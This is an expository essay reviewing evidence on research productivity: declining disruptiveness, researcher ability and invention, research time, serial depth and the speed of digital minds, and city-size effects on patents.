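Holst, Ginis and colleagues (2024) attribute the decline in disruptiveness to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so the paper gets the maximum disruptiveness score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such entries became relatively less common over time, which pulled the average down. Park and his co-authors mistakenly left them out of their plots but kept them in the analysis. A press account, *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, reports that Holst and his colleagues checked random samples of these entries and found that 93 per cent of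 the papers and 98 per cent of the patents did have references. They also found that even random citations reproduce the decline as long as these entries stay in the data (*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*).

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the decline remains when they use the dataset, index version and exclusions that their critics recommend. They stress that it is highly statistically significant in the critics' model. But with millions of papers, even a trivial decline would be statistically significant, so its size matters more. Park and colleagues maintain that the decline is also substantial.

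Measures of how disruptive patents are were also biased by a change in US law that let inventors cite patent applications as well as granted patents. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2023) corrects for this and other biases, and finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has increased since 1980, particularly since 2008. Average disruptiveness could still have fallen, because the total number of patents also rose.

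The decline is probably smaller than it first appeared, and it is weak evidence about β in any case. A longer reference list lowers a paper's score because later authors are more likely to cite something on the list. Changes in citation habits could therefore lower the index even if discoveries were as important as ever.

### Percentages, headcounts and patents

Chip research looks far more productive when measured by the number of transistors added instead of percentage growth, and several critics object to treating constant exponential growth as normal. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short note from a Washington research centre, says it is hardly surprising that doubling chip density takes many more researchers now that chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. A second note, *Should-Read*, adds that innovations naturally improve well-being less now that people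 are so much richer. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

The objection is strong for chips but much weaker elsewhere. US productivity has only roughly tripled since the 1930s, so the absolute gain per researcher has also fallen more than tenfold. Crop yields doubled while research on corn and soybean seed grew 23-fold, so each researcher now adds fewer bushels per acre as well as a smaller percentage. The medical figures, which were never percentages, fell too. However, Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, reject the conclusion for US agriculture. They accept that research effort has grown much faster than productivity, but object to how Bloom and colleagues define ideas and their production.

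The count of researchers is also uncertain. The national figure is based on spending on "intellectual property products", which includes films, music and books. It covers only the United States, although American companies also use foreign ideas. The adjustment for wages may also be wrong. If the average graduate has become less able, as Ekerdt and Wu estimate, then graduate pay understates the cost of hiring a researcher as able as those in the past, and the calculation overstates growth in the number of effective researchers. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used national income per person instead of graduate pay. The true fall could be considerably smaller than 41-fold, but these problems are unlikely to account for all of it.

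A more serious objection is that growth may fail to speed up with more researchers even if ideas are not getting harder to find. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that accelerates no faster when the driver presses harder on the pedal. The engine may have diminishing returns, but something else could be holding the car back.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested this with census records of nearly all private US employers from 1977 to 2021. They looked separately at how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. Patents, citations and breakthrough patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D all rose between 1977 and 2017. When a firm increased its R&D by 1 per cent, its patents rose by 0.26 per cent at the start of the period and by 0.48 per cent at the end. The link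 between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but the growth that patents could not explain fell.

Earlier studies may have missed this because they used listed companies, whose share of patents fell from 63 to 55 per cent. Fort and colleagues also find that patents per R&D dollar fell among listed companies, although citations and breakthroughs per dollar rose even there. They also object that economists can make the equation fit any data by choosing a new β for each period and industry, so a good fit is not evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

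Companies may just be patenting a larger share of their inventions, although the steady link between patents and growth is evidence against a general fall in patent quality. But Fort and colleagues acknowledge that growth may depend more on unpatented ideas, which could be getting scarcer. They also suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. If their main conclusion is right, adding researchers would produce more inventions than a β of 2.4 implies. The effect on national productivity could still be small, because turning inventions into growth would be as hard as before.

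### Larger populations in the long run

Over a much longer period, progress did speed up as the number of people grew. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that larger populations innovate faster, because they contain more potential inventors and everyone can use each invention. Before industrialisation, better technology mostly increased the population rather than incomes, so Kremer used population growth as a proxy for technological progress. From prehistory until about the 1960s, the world's population tended to grow faster the larger it was.

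Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The overall pattern is hard to dismiss, although there are only a few cases, the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climate, and the estimates of prehistoric population are little better than guesses.

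Bloom and colleagues note that Kremer considered a λ above 1, because people might be more inventive when they can exchange ideas with more people. His evidence can be explained without a λ that high, and it is compatible with a positive β. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology growth speeds up if each 1 per cent improvement in technology brings more than 3.2 per cent more research effort. For most of history, better farming fed more people, and more people made more discoveries. That feedback weakened in the twentieth century, when people in rich countries used their gains to live better and had fewer children. Digital minds could restore it if better technology made them cheaper to build and run.

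## How much more do people with higher measured ability discover?

People who do better on ability tests are more likely to invent things and publish research, even within the top 1 per cent. People seem to be two to four times as likely to become inventors for each additional standard deviation of ability (15 IQ points). Some of that difference comes from family background and competition for research jobs, so raising everyone's ability would probably have a smaller effect.

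### What the tests measure

An IQ test is a set of short problems in reasoning, vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and spatial thinking. People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the others, so psychologists combine the results into a single score. They rank each person against others of the same age and fit the ranks to a normal curve with a mean of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15. About 16 per cent of people score above 115, 2.3 per cent above 130 and one in 740 above 145.

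An IQ score is a rank, not an amount of ability. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not 40 per cent cleverer than someone with an IQ of 100, and the step from 130 to 145 may be larger or smaller than the step from 100 to 115. Ability therefore cannot have an elasticity in the strict sense, because "1 per cent more IQ" has no clear meaning. We can only ask by what factor output rises per standard deviation (SD) of IQ.

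Mathematics tests measure something narrower than general intelligence, but the overlap is large. According to Lubinski and Benbow (2021), the combined mathematics and verbal score on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, is an excellent measure of general intelligence among students of above-average ability.

*The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion and colleagues, 2017) compared Finnish men's scores on an army entrance test with patent records. About 1 per cent of the men became inventors. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) reports that scoring in the top tenth raised the chance by 2 to 3 percentage points. Men in the top tenth therefore became inventors at three or four times the average rate, but 96 or 97 per cent of them never did. The test predicts differences between large groups quite well, but it is little use to an employer judging a single applicant.

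### Does ability stop mattering above an IQ of 120?

Many people believe the threshold hypothesis, which says that ability helps only up to a point. The psychologist Stewart-Williams notes in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* that supporters usually put the threshold at an IQ of 120, which about one person in eleven exceeds. Gardner, MacKinnon and Renzulli are among the researchers who have suggested a threshold (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001). If the hypothesis is right, a laboratory gains nothing by preferring a candidate with an IQ of 150 to one with an IQ of 125.

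The Finnish figures cannot settle this. The top tenth begins at an IQ of about 119, so the figures mostly compare people above the supposed threshold with people below it. A proper test needs many people with IQs well above 120 and an exam hard enough to tell them apart.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) has both. From 1972 its researchers gave the SAT, which is meant for students about to leave school, to able children of 12 or 13. Ordinary school tests are too easy to separate such children, because most of them get nearly everything right. Benbow (2009) points out that the top 1 per cent extends from an IQ of about 137 to over 200, which is more than a third of the whole range. (The upper figure is doubtful. On a normal curve, at most one or two people alive would have an IQ of 200.)

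*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) reports on 1,586 SMPY members, all from the top 1 per cent of ability, over more than 25 years. The researchers grouped them by highest degree because clever children tend to get more education, which might by itself explain their success. Within each group (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), people with higher mathematics scores in early adolescence were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication.

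Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,975 members of the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) for 20 years. They reported that differences in early test scores within the top 1 per cent predicted doctorates, income, patents and tenure at leading American universities. When SMPY researchers divided members into quarters by early score, 13.2 per cent of the top quarter had patents, compared with 4.8 per cent of the bottom quarter. Even the bottom quarter had scored far above the equivalent of an IQ of 120.

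Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) compared 320 SMPY members who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 as children with 259 equally high scorers from Duke University's talent search.

| Group | Doctorate | At least one patent |
|---|---|---|
| General US population | under 2% | about 1% |
| Top 1 per cent, bottom quarter | – | 4.8% |
| Top 1 per cent, top quarter | – | 13.2% |
| Top 1 in 10,000, SMPY | 44% | 15% |
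| Top 1 in 10,000, Duke | 37% | 9% |

In the last two rows, people in the top 1 in 10,000 were not clearly more likely to hold a patent than people in the top quarter of the top 1 per cent. This is weak evidence against the idea that more ability brings more invention. The highest scorers could qualify on either mathematical or verbal ability, and people whose main strength is verbal have no particular reason to patent anything. They were also only about 40 when the researchers checked, and counting people with at least one patent treats someone with 20 the same as someone with one. According to Vanderbilt University (2014), the SMPY group of 320 had published 392 refereed papers in science and mathematics by the age of 38. That is little more than one each on average, so most did not become productive scientists.

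The SMPY results are strong evidence against a threshold at 120, at least for patents and papers. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) reach the same conclusion in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*. The SMPY results are much weaker evidence on whether the gains grow or shrink beyond the top 1 in 400 or so, where the samples are small.

The threshold seemed so plausible partly because tests that are too easy give everyone at the top the same score, which hides their real differences. Another reason is that researchers often studied people who had already succeeded. Suppose a university admits doctoral students on ability and drive together. A student admitted with unusually low ability must have unusually high drive. Among admitted students, those with less ability therefore tend to have more drive, so ability may hardly predict their success even though it matters a great deal in the population.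 The same problem can arise when comparing people who all have doctorates, which makes it more impressive that Park, Lubinski and Benbow still found a difference.

### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Each country sends up to six students, who each attempt six problems worth seven points apiece. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000, and counted their publications and citations in mathematics up to 2015. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11.

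Each additional point a contestant scored went with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations, after adjusting for country and year. An 11-point lead over a teammate therefore predicts about a third more publications and about 60 per cent more citations. The same lead went with a chance of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians that was about 1.1 percentage points higher, and only 1 per cent of contestants achieved that honour. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

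The scores still predict achievement in this sample, where nearly everyone has exceptional mathematical ability. They should not if ability stopped mattering above a threshold of 120. The relation also seems steeper for rare achievements than for routine ones. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that a gold medallist is 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the top ten mathematics schools. This estimate is very rough because only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won a Fields Medal. The medal also goes only to people aged 40 or under, which favours those who start early.

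Agarwal and colleagues repeated the exercise with a much wider set of prizes. They searched for 2,124 winners of 126 major science prizes between 2010 and 2023 among participants in five science olympiads, and found 107, or 5 per cent. Mathematics olympiad contestants had won 12.6 per cent of the mathematics prizes. One in 56 gold medallists from the mathematics olympiad went on to win a major prize, compared with about one in 150 silver medallists and one in 862 people with a first degree from Caltech, the most successful university in the comparison.

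The other olympiads predict prizes far less well. Participants in the chemistry olympiad have won one prize, and those in the biology olympiad none. The biology olympiad began only in 1990, so its alumni may be too young to have won. Age does not explain the result for chemistry, because the chemistry olympiad is about as old as the physics olympiad, whose participants have won nine. Perhaps mathematics and physics reward quick problem-solving more than laboratory subjects do. If so, a factor estimated from mathematicians is too high for science as a whole.

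Olympiad problems also differ from research problems. Contestants have a few hours to solve problems with known solutions, without books or colleagues. Researchers have to choose their own problems and may spend years on one before learning that it was the wrong choice. Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much of a contestant's talent is innate and how much comes from practice. High scores could also *cause* later success by raising contestants' confidence or helping them get into better universities. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge in their appendix that they cannot test this directly.

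### Interests, family and luck

The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that research output is the product of eight qualities, including choosing a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and persisting through criticism. A person who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at all eight would produce 1.5^8, or about 26 times, as much. This could explain the huge differences in output between scientists with fairly similar test scores. But someone who is 50 per cent better at only one quality would produce only 50 per cent more, so raising test scores would not have much effect if the other seven qualities stayed the same.

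How much people discover also depends on what they want to do. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, followed 2,409 SMPY members and examined both their total mathematics and verbal scores and the gap between the two. The total helped to predict creative achievement, and the gap predicted its field. Members who were stronger in mathematics were more likely to go into science and technology, and those with stronger verbal scores into literature and the humanities. Lubinski (2006) reports that more of SMPY's mathematically gifted men than women entered mathematics and science. The women earned advanced degrees at a similar rate, but more often in law, medicine, administration or the social sciences. Among the 500 top olympiad scorers of 2000 whom Agarwal and colleagues traced, 42 per cent did not earn a doctorate.

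Able children also tend to have educated parents, good schools and encouragement, which explain part of the correlation between ability and invention. The best evidence that ability itself matters is Aghion and colleagues' finding that IQ still predicted inventing when they compared Finnish brothers close in age. Such brothers share most of their family background, so it is unlikely to explain the result, though they still differ in health, friends and ambition.

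Luck also affects scientific success. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), found that a scientist's most cited paper is about equally likely to fall anywhere in their sequence of publications. They reproduced this pattern by modelling each paper's impact as the product of two numbers, one fixed throughout the scientist's career and one drawn at random for each paper. Because of the random number, a single great discovery is rather weak evidence about the person who made it. The fixed number varies greatly between scientists, so success is not all luck. But that number is estimated from citations, not test scores, and it may reflect good training or a famous laboratory as much as ability.

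A few researchers have compared countries, using national average IQs that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen compiled. These data are too poor for this purpose. Many of the averages rest on small and unrepresentative samples, and for some countries Lynn and Vanhanen filled in a value from neighbouring ones. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many higher-scoring African samples without a consistent rule. Even with good data, differences in wealth would confound the comparison, because richer countries have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores, and bigger research budgets, which raise the number of patents.

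### What if everyone were abler?

Small changes in an average have large effects on the number of people at the extremes. Suppose that ability follows a normal curve and that everyone's ability rises by 1 SD. An IQ of 145, which was 3 SD above the old average, is then only 2 SD above the new one. The share of people above it rises about 17-fold, from 0.135 to 2.28 per cent. In a city of a million, that means 22,750 people instead of 1,350.

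| Old line | Share above it before | Share above it after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 SD (IQ 115) | 15.9% | 50% | 3 times |
| +2 SD (IQ 130) | 2.28% | 15.9% | 7 times |
| +3 SD (IQ 145) | 0.135% | 2.28% | 17 times |
| +4 SD (IQ 160) | 0.003% | 0.135% | 43 times |

The arithmetic is correct, but there would be 17 times as many discoveries only if people above the old line made all of them. The figure of 17 also depends on an arbitrary choice of line. In the table, a line 1 SD higher gives 43 times and a line 1 SD lower gives 7.

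A better approach is to estimate how fast the chance of inventing rises with ability. If each extra SD multiplies it by the same factor, the Finnish figures imply a factor of 2.1 to 2.8. The SMPY figures imply about 4, because the top quarter's patent rate was 2.75 times the bottom quarter's, and the average abilities of those groups differ by only about 0.73 SD on a normal curve. With a factor of 4, raising everyone's ability by 1 SD would quadruple the number of inventors.

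At that rate, people above the old +3 SD line account for about 5 of every 100 inventors today. After the change there would be 400 inventors for every 100 now, and about 108 of them would be above the line. The number above the line rises about twentyfold, but people below it still account for most of the increase because so few inventors are above it today. Similarly, Olympiad participants have won 5 per cent of recent major science prizes, so having 17 times as many of them would by itself raise the amount of prize-worthy work by about 80 per cent.

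Even a factor of 4 is probably too high for a whole population. A student with a high score gets a doctoral place partly because other applicants scored lower. If everyone improved equally, universities would have better researchers but no more places for them. More able researchers would also duplicate one another's work, so quadrupling the effective number of researchers would multiply the rate of discovery by 2.8 if λ is 0.75, and by 1.7 if λ is 0.4.

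The factor may also be too low. A test at 13 measures adult ability with considerable error, which makes the relation look weaker than it is. Counting patent-holders gives a minor gadget the same weight as the transistor, and the olympiad results suggest that ability matters more for exceptional work. If some problems are beyond anyone below a certain level of ability, the number of people above that level could matter a great deal for those problems, but nobody has measured how many such problems exist.

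All of this concerns a general rise in ability. Adding only people from the top of the range would be quite different, and an owner of digital minds could do that by copying the most able ones.

### Able children without opportunity

Many children who could become scientists never do. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Chetty, Bell and colleagues, 2017) linked the patent records of more than a million American inventors to tax records and, for some people, to school test scores. Children who did well in mathematics at about age eight were much more likely to become inventors. But children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes, and differences in early test scores explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children.

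Part of the rest seems to come from childhood exposure to inventors. Children whose families moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, and they tended to invent in the technologies common there. General ability can't easily explain why children would go into medical devices in one city and software in another. Chetty and colleagues estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from lower-income families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families. This is about as large as the most generous estimate for a 1 SD rise in everyone's ability. Both estimates assume that companies and laboratories would have work for all the additional inventors.

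Agarwal and Gaule found a similar loss between countries. Olympiad contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer mathematics publications and 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants with the same score from rich countries, and were about half as likely to earn a doctorate from a top school. Some may have chosen better-paid careers, although Agarwal and Gaule did not find them more likely to hold visible industry jobs or work in other academic subjects. They may also have trained harder for the contest, in which case their scores would overstate their ability relative to contestants from rich countries.

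If contestants from poorer countries had produced as much as those from rich ones, the whole group would have had about 10 per cent more publications and 17 per cent more citations. The gains are modest because the calculation includes only teenagers who reached the olympiad. High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's population but supplied 64 per cent of the gold medallists. The limit of six contestants per country exaggerates the imbalance, since India can send no more than Luxembourg, but many gifted children in poor countries never hear of the contest.

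Talent searches in rich countries have the same weakness. Nature (2016) quotes the developmental psychologist Dona Matthews as worrying about the many children these tests miss, and reports that the problem is worst in poor and rural districts. The SMPY results describe children whose parents or teachers entered them for an exam. An equally able child whom nobody entered would probably have had fewer patents and papers, so the SMPY rates reflect ability with support more than ability alone.

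## Does more research time produce proportionally more results?

Extra research time probably produces more results, but less than proportionally unless money and equipment increase too. There is less evidence about time than about the number of researchers or their ability, partly because "more time" can mean several things. Researchers can spend more hours a week on research, work for longer stretches or longer careers, or think faster. Most studies look at weekly hours, and a few at longer and more secure funding. Nobody can speed up a human brain, so claims about faster thinking rest on argument rather than measurement.

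Research time can be more useful when it comes in longer stretches. Suppose a mathematician needs half an hour to get back into a problem after each interruption. She gets two hours of useful work from four separate hours, but three and a half from a single four-hour block. A longer career has a similar advantage, because training takes up a smaller share of it. Someone who finishes training at 30 and retires at 75 instead of 65 has 29 per cent more research years with no extra training. Sinatra and her colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper can come late in a career, so those extra years can be productive.

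### How professors spend their week

For *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) surveyed professors at about 150 of the largest American research universities. Only 3.3 per cent of the people they emailed completed the survey. Respondents had publication and grant records similar to those of non-respondents, but medical schools were under-represented.

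In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), Bertolotti, Myers and Tham analysed the answers of 4,003 of these professors. On average, they expected to work 48.6 hours a week over the next five years but to spend only 18.5 of those hours on research, with 18.1 on teaching and other work, 7.5 on administration and 4.5 on fundraising. Tenured and tenure-track staff at Iowa State University reported working a longer week but spending a similar share of it on research and creative work, 21.6 of 54.8 hours (*Report shows how a faculty work week is spent*, Inside Iowa State, 2019).

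Even research hours include a lot of paperwork. In 2012 the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American research institutions and federal agencies, surveyed leaders of federally funded projects. The more than 13,000 who answered said they spent 42.3 per cent of their research time on administrative requirements, the same share as in 2006, according to the National Academies. Removing all these requirements would give them 73 per cent more time for the research itself, but some of the rules protect patients or prevent fraud.

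Applying for grants also takes time. Lead investigators spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal and their co-investigators 55 hours, according to *To Apply or Not to Apply* (2015). An average professor spends 18.5 hours a week on research, so 116 hours is more than six weeks of research time. That time is not all lost, because writing a proposal can improve the research plan.

A professor who did nothing but research for 48.6 hours a week would do 2.6 times as many hours of research as now, and a program that did research around the clock would do about nine times as many.

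### From hours to results

Professors who publish the most in a year are not always those who publish the most per hour of research. Myers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the two measures. Some professors with few publications have heavy teaching loads but publish a lot for the hours they spend on research, especially those who are not on the tenure track. This does not show that they would keep up the same rate with more hours. If everyone's first ten hours of research a week were the most productive, people with little research time would have a higher hourly rate for that reason alone.

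Bertolotti and colleagues took a less direct route. They asked professors how much salary they would give up for an extra $250,000 or $1 million of research money, or to be rid of administrative duties. The median professor would pay 10 cents for a dollar of research money and $68 for one hour less of administration. From these answers and the professors' actual hours and budgets, Bertolotti and colleagues estimated an equation for each person:

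output = productivity × funding^γ × (research time)^(1−γ)

The exponent γ (gamma) describes how much a person's research depends on money, so 1 − γ is the elasticity of output to research time. For about 80 per cent of the professors, γ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, which puts the elasticity to time between 0.4 and 0.8. Doubling their research hours without more money would raise their output by 32 to 74 per cent. Time matters most in the social sciences and least in chemistry and engineering, which need expensive equipment.

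These numbers are plausible, but they aren't a test of whether results are proportional to time. Bertolotti and colleagues assumed that the two exponents add up to 1, so in their model doubling both time and money always doubles output. They also relied on professors' beliefs about their own productivity and on hypothetical choices. The estimates describe single researchers, so they leave out duplication between researchers.

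In the same model, the effect of extra time depends heavily on who gets it. After adjusting for field and other differences, professors at the 90th percentile believe they are about 30 times as productive as those at the 10th. Moving existing funding and duties between professors could raise total output by about 160 per cent, which Bertolotti and colleagues regard as an upper bound. These differences also make it hard to evaluate sabbaticals and teaching relief by comparing professors who receive them with those who don't. If a university gives free terms to its most promising researchers, they will publish more than their colleagues even if the free time has no effect.

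### The pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic forced many scientists to spend less time on research. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, compared surveys of American and European scientists from April 2020 and January 2021. In April 2020 scientists were working 7.1 hours a week less than before the pandemic, a fall of about 14 per cent. By January 2021 the gap had shrunk to 2.2 hours.

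Scientists who worked on COVID-19 in 2020 reported almost no change in output. The others reported these changes:

| Measure | Change from before the pandemic |
|---|---|
| Total work time (January 2021) | −5% |
| New publications (2020) | −9% |
| New submissions (2020) | −15% |
| New projects (2020) | −36% |

Dividing 36 by 5 would give an elasticity of about 7, which is not credible. The figure for work time describes January 2021, when most scientists had recovered their hours, while the figures for output cover the whole of 2020. Scientists had also lost access to laboratories, field sites and colleagues. The small fall in publications does not give a better estimate, because many papers published in 2020 reported earlier work. The fall in new projects is more worrying, because a scientist typically starts only about three a year, and those who did not work on COVID-19 started about one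 fewer.

Comparing groups of scientists gives a little evidence about the effect of research time. *Impact of Covid-19 on research output by gender across countries* reports that, in an early survey by Myers and others, research time fell by 17 per cent more for scientists with a child aged five or under and by 5 per cent more for women. Gao and colleagues found that women and parents of young children also had the largest falls in new projects, as one would expect if time matters. But parents at home with small children also lost sleep and quiet, and may have put off risky new work for reasons that had little to do with their hours.

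Among the 797 early-career researchers in *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects*, 42 per cent spent less time on research during the pandemic than before it, and 30 per cent spent more. Comparing the later output of these two groups might give a better estimate of how research time affects output, provided that their access to laboratories had changed in the same way.

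### Longer and more secure funding

The best-known study of longer time horizons is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011). It compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, with winners of prestigious early-career prizes who were funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder. Howard Hughes supports its investigators for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Standard NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more specific plans.

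They estimated that Howard Hughes funding raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The investigators also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that the investigators took greater risks, as one would expect of people who don't have to show results soon.

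The study cannot show how much of this came from time. Howard Hughes also pays its investigators' salaries and much of their research costs, and the prestige of the appointment may attract good students and extra citations. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for the scientists' earlier records, but a selection committee can see promise that publications don't yet show. Nintil suggests the effect may be too good to be true. It also notes that the programme serves a narrow elite and that Azoulay is unsure how well the approach would scale.

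Job security does not always bring more research time. According to Myers and colleagues, professors' administrative duties often jump when they get tenure, which can explain much of the fall in their research hours. Simply comparing professors before and after tenure would therefore mix the effect of job security with the effect of more administrative work.

### Ten people for one year, or one person for ten

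Ten researchers working for one year supply as many hours as one researcher working for ten years, but they can't do the same things, because some steps need the results of earlier steps. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls this property of time "serial causal depth". His example is that nobody can invent jet planes at the same time as internal combustion engines.

Brooks's law, which the computer scientist Fred Brooks stated in 1975, says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced programmers have to stop work to train the newcomers, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team, from 10 pairs among five people to 190 among 20. The law is about people who join late, so it doesn't show that a team that was large from the start would be slower than a small one. Copies of an AI or a brain emulation that had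 already worked on the project would not need the training, but they would still have to coordinate.

In an online debate about AI, Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed how much this matters. Hanson defended the economists' custom of starting with a single quantity of labour that combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. Yudkowsky replied that having 100 times as many people is nowhere near as useful as working for 100 times as many years. In his view, science advances by picking the best ideas of each generation and building on them, while a larger population only improves the best ideas within a generation.

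To illustrate his point, suppose that scientists produce 100 ideas a year, that the quality of ideas follows a normal curve, and that only the best idea of the year counts. On average, that idea will be 2.5 SD better than a typical one. With ten times as many scientists and 1,000 ideas, the best will be 3.2 SD better, a gain of less than 30 per cent. But over ten years the original scientists would make ten advances of 2.5 SD, or 25 SD in total if the advances simply add up. The difference is this large only because the example counts just the best idea each year. If scientists could use all the good ideas at once, ten times as many people would achieve far more.

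Yudkowsky also argued that speed is at least as good as numbers. Someone with computers 100 times as fast could run the same digital researchers 100 times as fast, run 100 times as many at the old speed, or do a mixture of both. They would choose whatever worked best, so he concluded that they must gain at least as much as they would from speeding up time a hundredfold. The first part of this argument is sound, but the conclusion goes too far because faster computers speed up the researchers' thinking, whereas speeding up time would also speed up experiments, the building of equipment and everyone else's discoveries.

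*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has the same difficulty when it argues that human science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra people. Yudkowsky notes that Intel has not hired twice as many researchers to produce new chips twice as fast, which suggests that its future discoveries depend on earlier ones. But an extra decade also brings better instruments and discoveries from elsewhere, and Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might be waiting for those outside discoveries. Yudkowsky also admits that he has little close knowledge of most scientific fields, and he blames much of the poor return on extra scientists on problems with human institutions, which might not affect digital minds.

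The idea production function follows Hanson's convention of giving the same result for ten times as many researchers as for researchers who are ten times as fast. This probably underestimates the benefit of speed in fields such as pure mathematics, because a fast thinker doesn't duplicate her own earlier work. It may greatly overestimate that benefit in fields where researchers have to wait for experiments.

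### When experiments set the pace

The benefit of faster thinking therefore depends on the field. Yudkowsky gives theoretical mathematics as an example of a field limited only by the speed of thought. Astronomy and high-energy physics are at the other extreme, because researchers compete for time on telescopes and particle accelerators. In his view, astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited by telescope time.

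He thinks most fields are closer to mathematics in this respect, because most laboratories close overnight, and if equipment were the scarce input, somebody would use it then. This is good evidence that equipment doesn't limit the pace of research now, but it supports only a modest speed-up. If a laboratory is open for eight hours a day, researchers who never slept could use it three times as much. After that, the equipment would be running all the time, so even researchers who thought 100 times as fast could not get more time on it.

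Yudkowsky replies that people have had little reason to build faster instruments while slow human thinking has limited the pace of research. If thinking became fast and cheap, investors would fund instruments instead. Faster thinkers might also learn more from existing data. Both replies are reasonable, but he concedes that building new instruments takes much longer than rewriting software, so experiments could delay progress for some time.

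A simple example shows how strict the limit can be. Suppose a project takes twelve months, six for thinking and six for experiments that nobody can speed up, and the researcher can't do both at once. The last column of the table shows how many such projects fit into ten years if each needs the results of the one before.

| Speed of thought | Length of project | Projects in ten years |
|---|---|---|
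| Normal | 12 months | 10 |
| 2 times | 9 months | 13.3 |
| 10 times | 6.6 months | 18.2 |
| 100 times | 6.06 months | 19.8 |
| Infinite | 6 months | 20 |

Infinitely fast thought would only halve the length of the project, and thinking ten times as fast would achieve most of that gain. A fast thinker could work on other projects while waiting, so the total number of results could rise much more than twofold if there were enough equipment. But a project that depends on another's results would still have to wait six months for them.

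More equipment can sometimes replace waiting. Suppose the six months consist of three two-month experiments, and the design of each depends on the result of the one before. If every experiment has three possible results, a laboratory could finish in two months by running all the versions it might need at the same time. It would have to run 13 experiments instead of three, or 111 if each had ten possible results.

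## Do more densely connected researchers discover more?

Contact with other researchers seems to help researchers make discoveries, but less than the growth of cities and networks suggests. The largest well-measured effect comes from the split between Allied and German science after 1914, which cut some scientists' output by about 30 per cent. Several other studies find no effect. Very close contact can also do harm, because a group may settle on one answer before anyone has properly tried the others.

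### Patents and city size

Large cities produce more patents per person than small ones. *Invention in the city* (Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky, 2007) compared 331 US metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2001 and found that patents rise with population to the power of 1.29. A city twice as large therefore gets about 2.45 times as many patents, or 22 per cent more per person.

An obvious explanation is that people in large cities meet more people, since the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the population. *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008) assumes that such network effects are at work and derives a realistic range of exponents from them.

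The American data favour a duller explanation. Bettencourt and colleagues found that the number of inventors rises with population to the power of 1.24, almost as fast as the number of patents, while patents per inventor hardly change with city size. Large cities have more inventors per person, but those inventors are no more productive than inventors elsewhere. The networks of people who had patented together did not explain the pattern either. In the average city, only 2 per cent of possible pairs of inventors shared a patent in 1980, and 5 per cent in 2000. (Shared patents miss most conversations, so this does not rule out an effect of contact.)

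Inventors moving to large cities can push the exponent above 1 even if the total number of inventions stays the same. Suppose one city has a million people and 1,000 inventors, another has two million people and 2,000 inventors, and every inventor gets one patent a year. The exponent is 1. If 130 inventors then move from the smaller city to the larger one, the smaller city has 870 inventors and the larger has 2,130. The larger city now gets 2.45 times as many patents as the smaller one, an exponent of 1.29, but the two cities together still get 3,000 a year.

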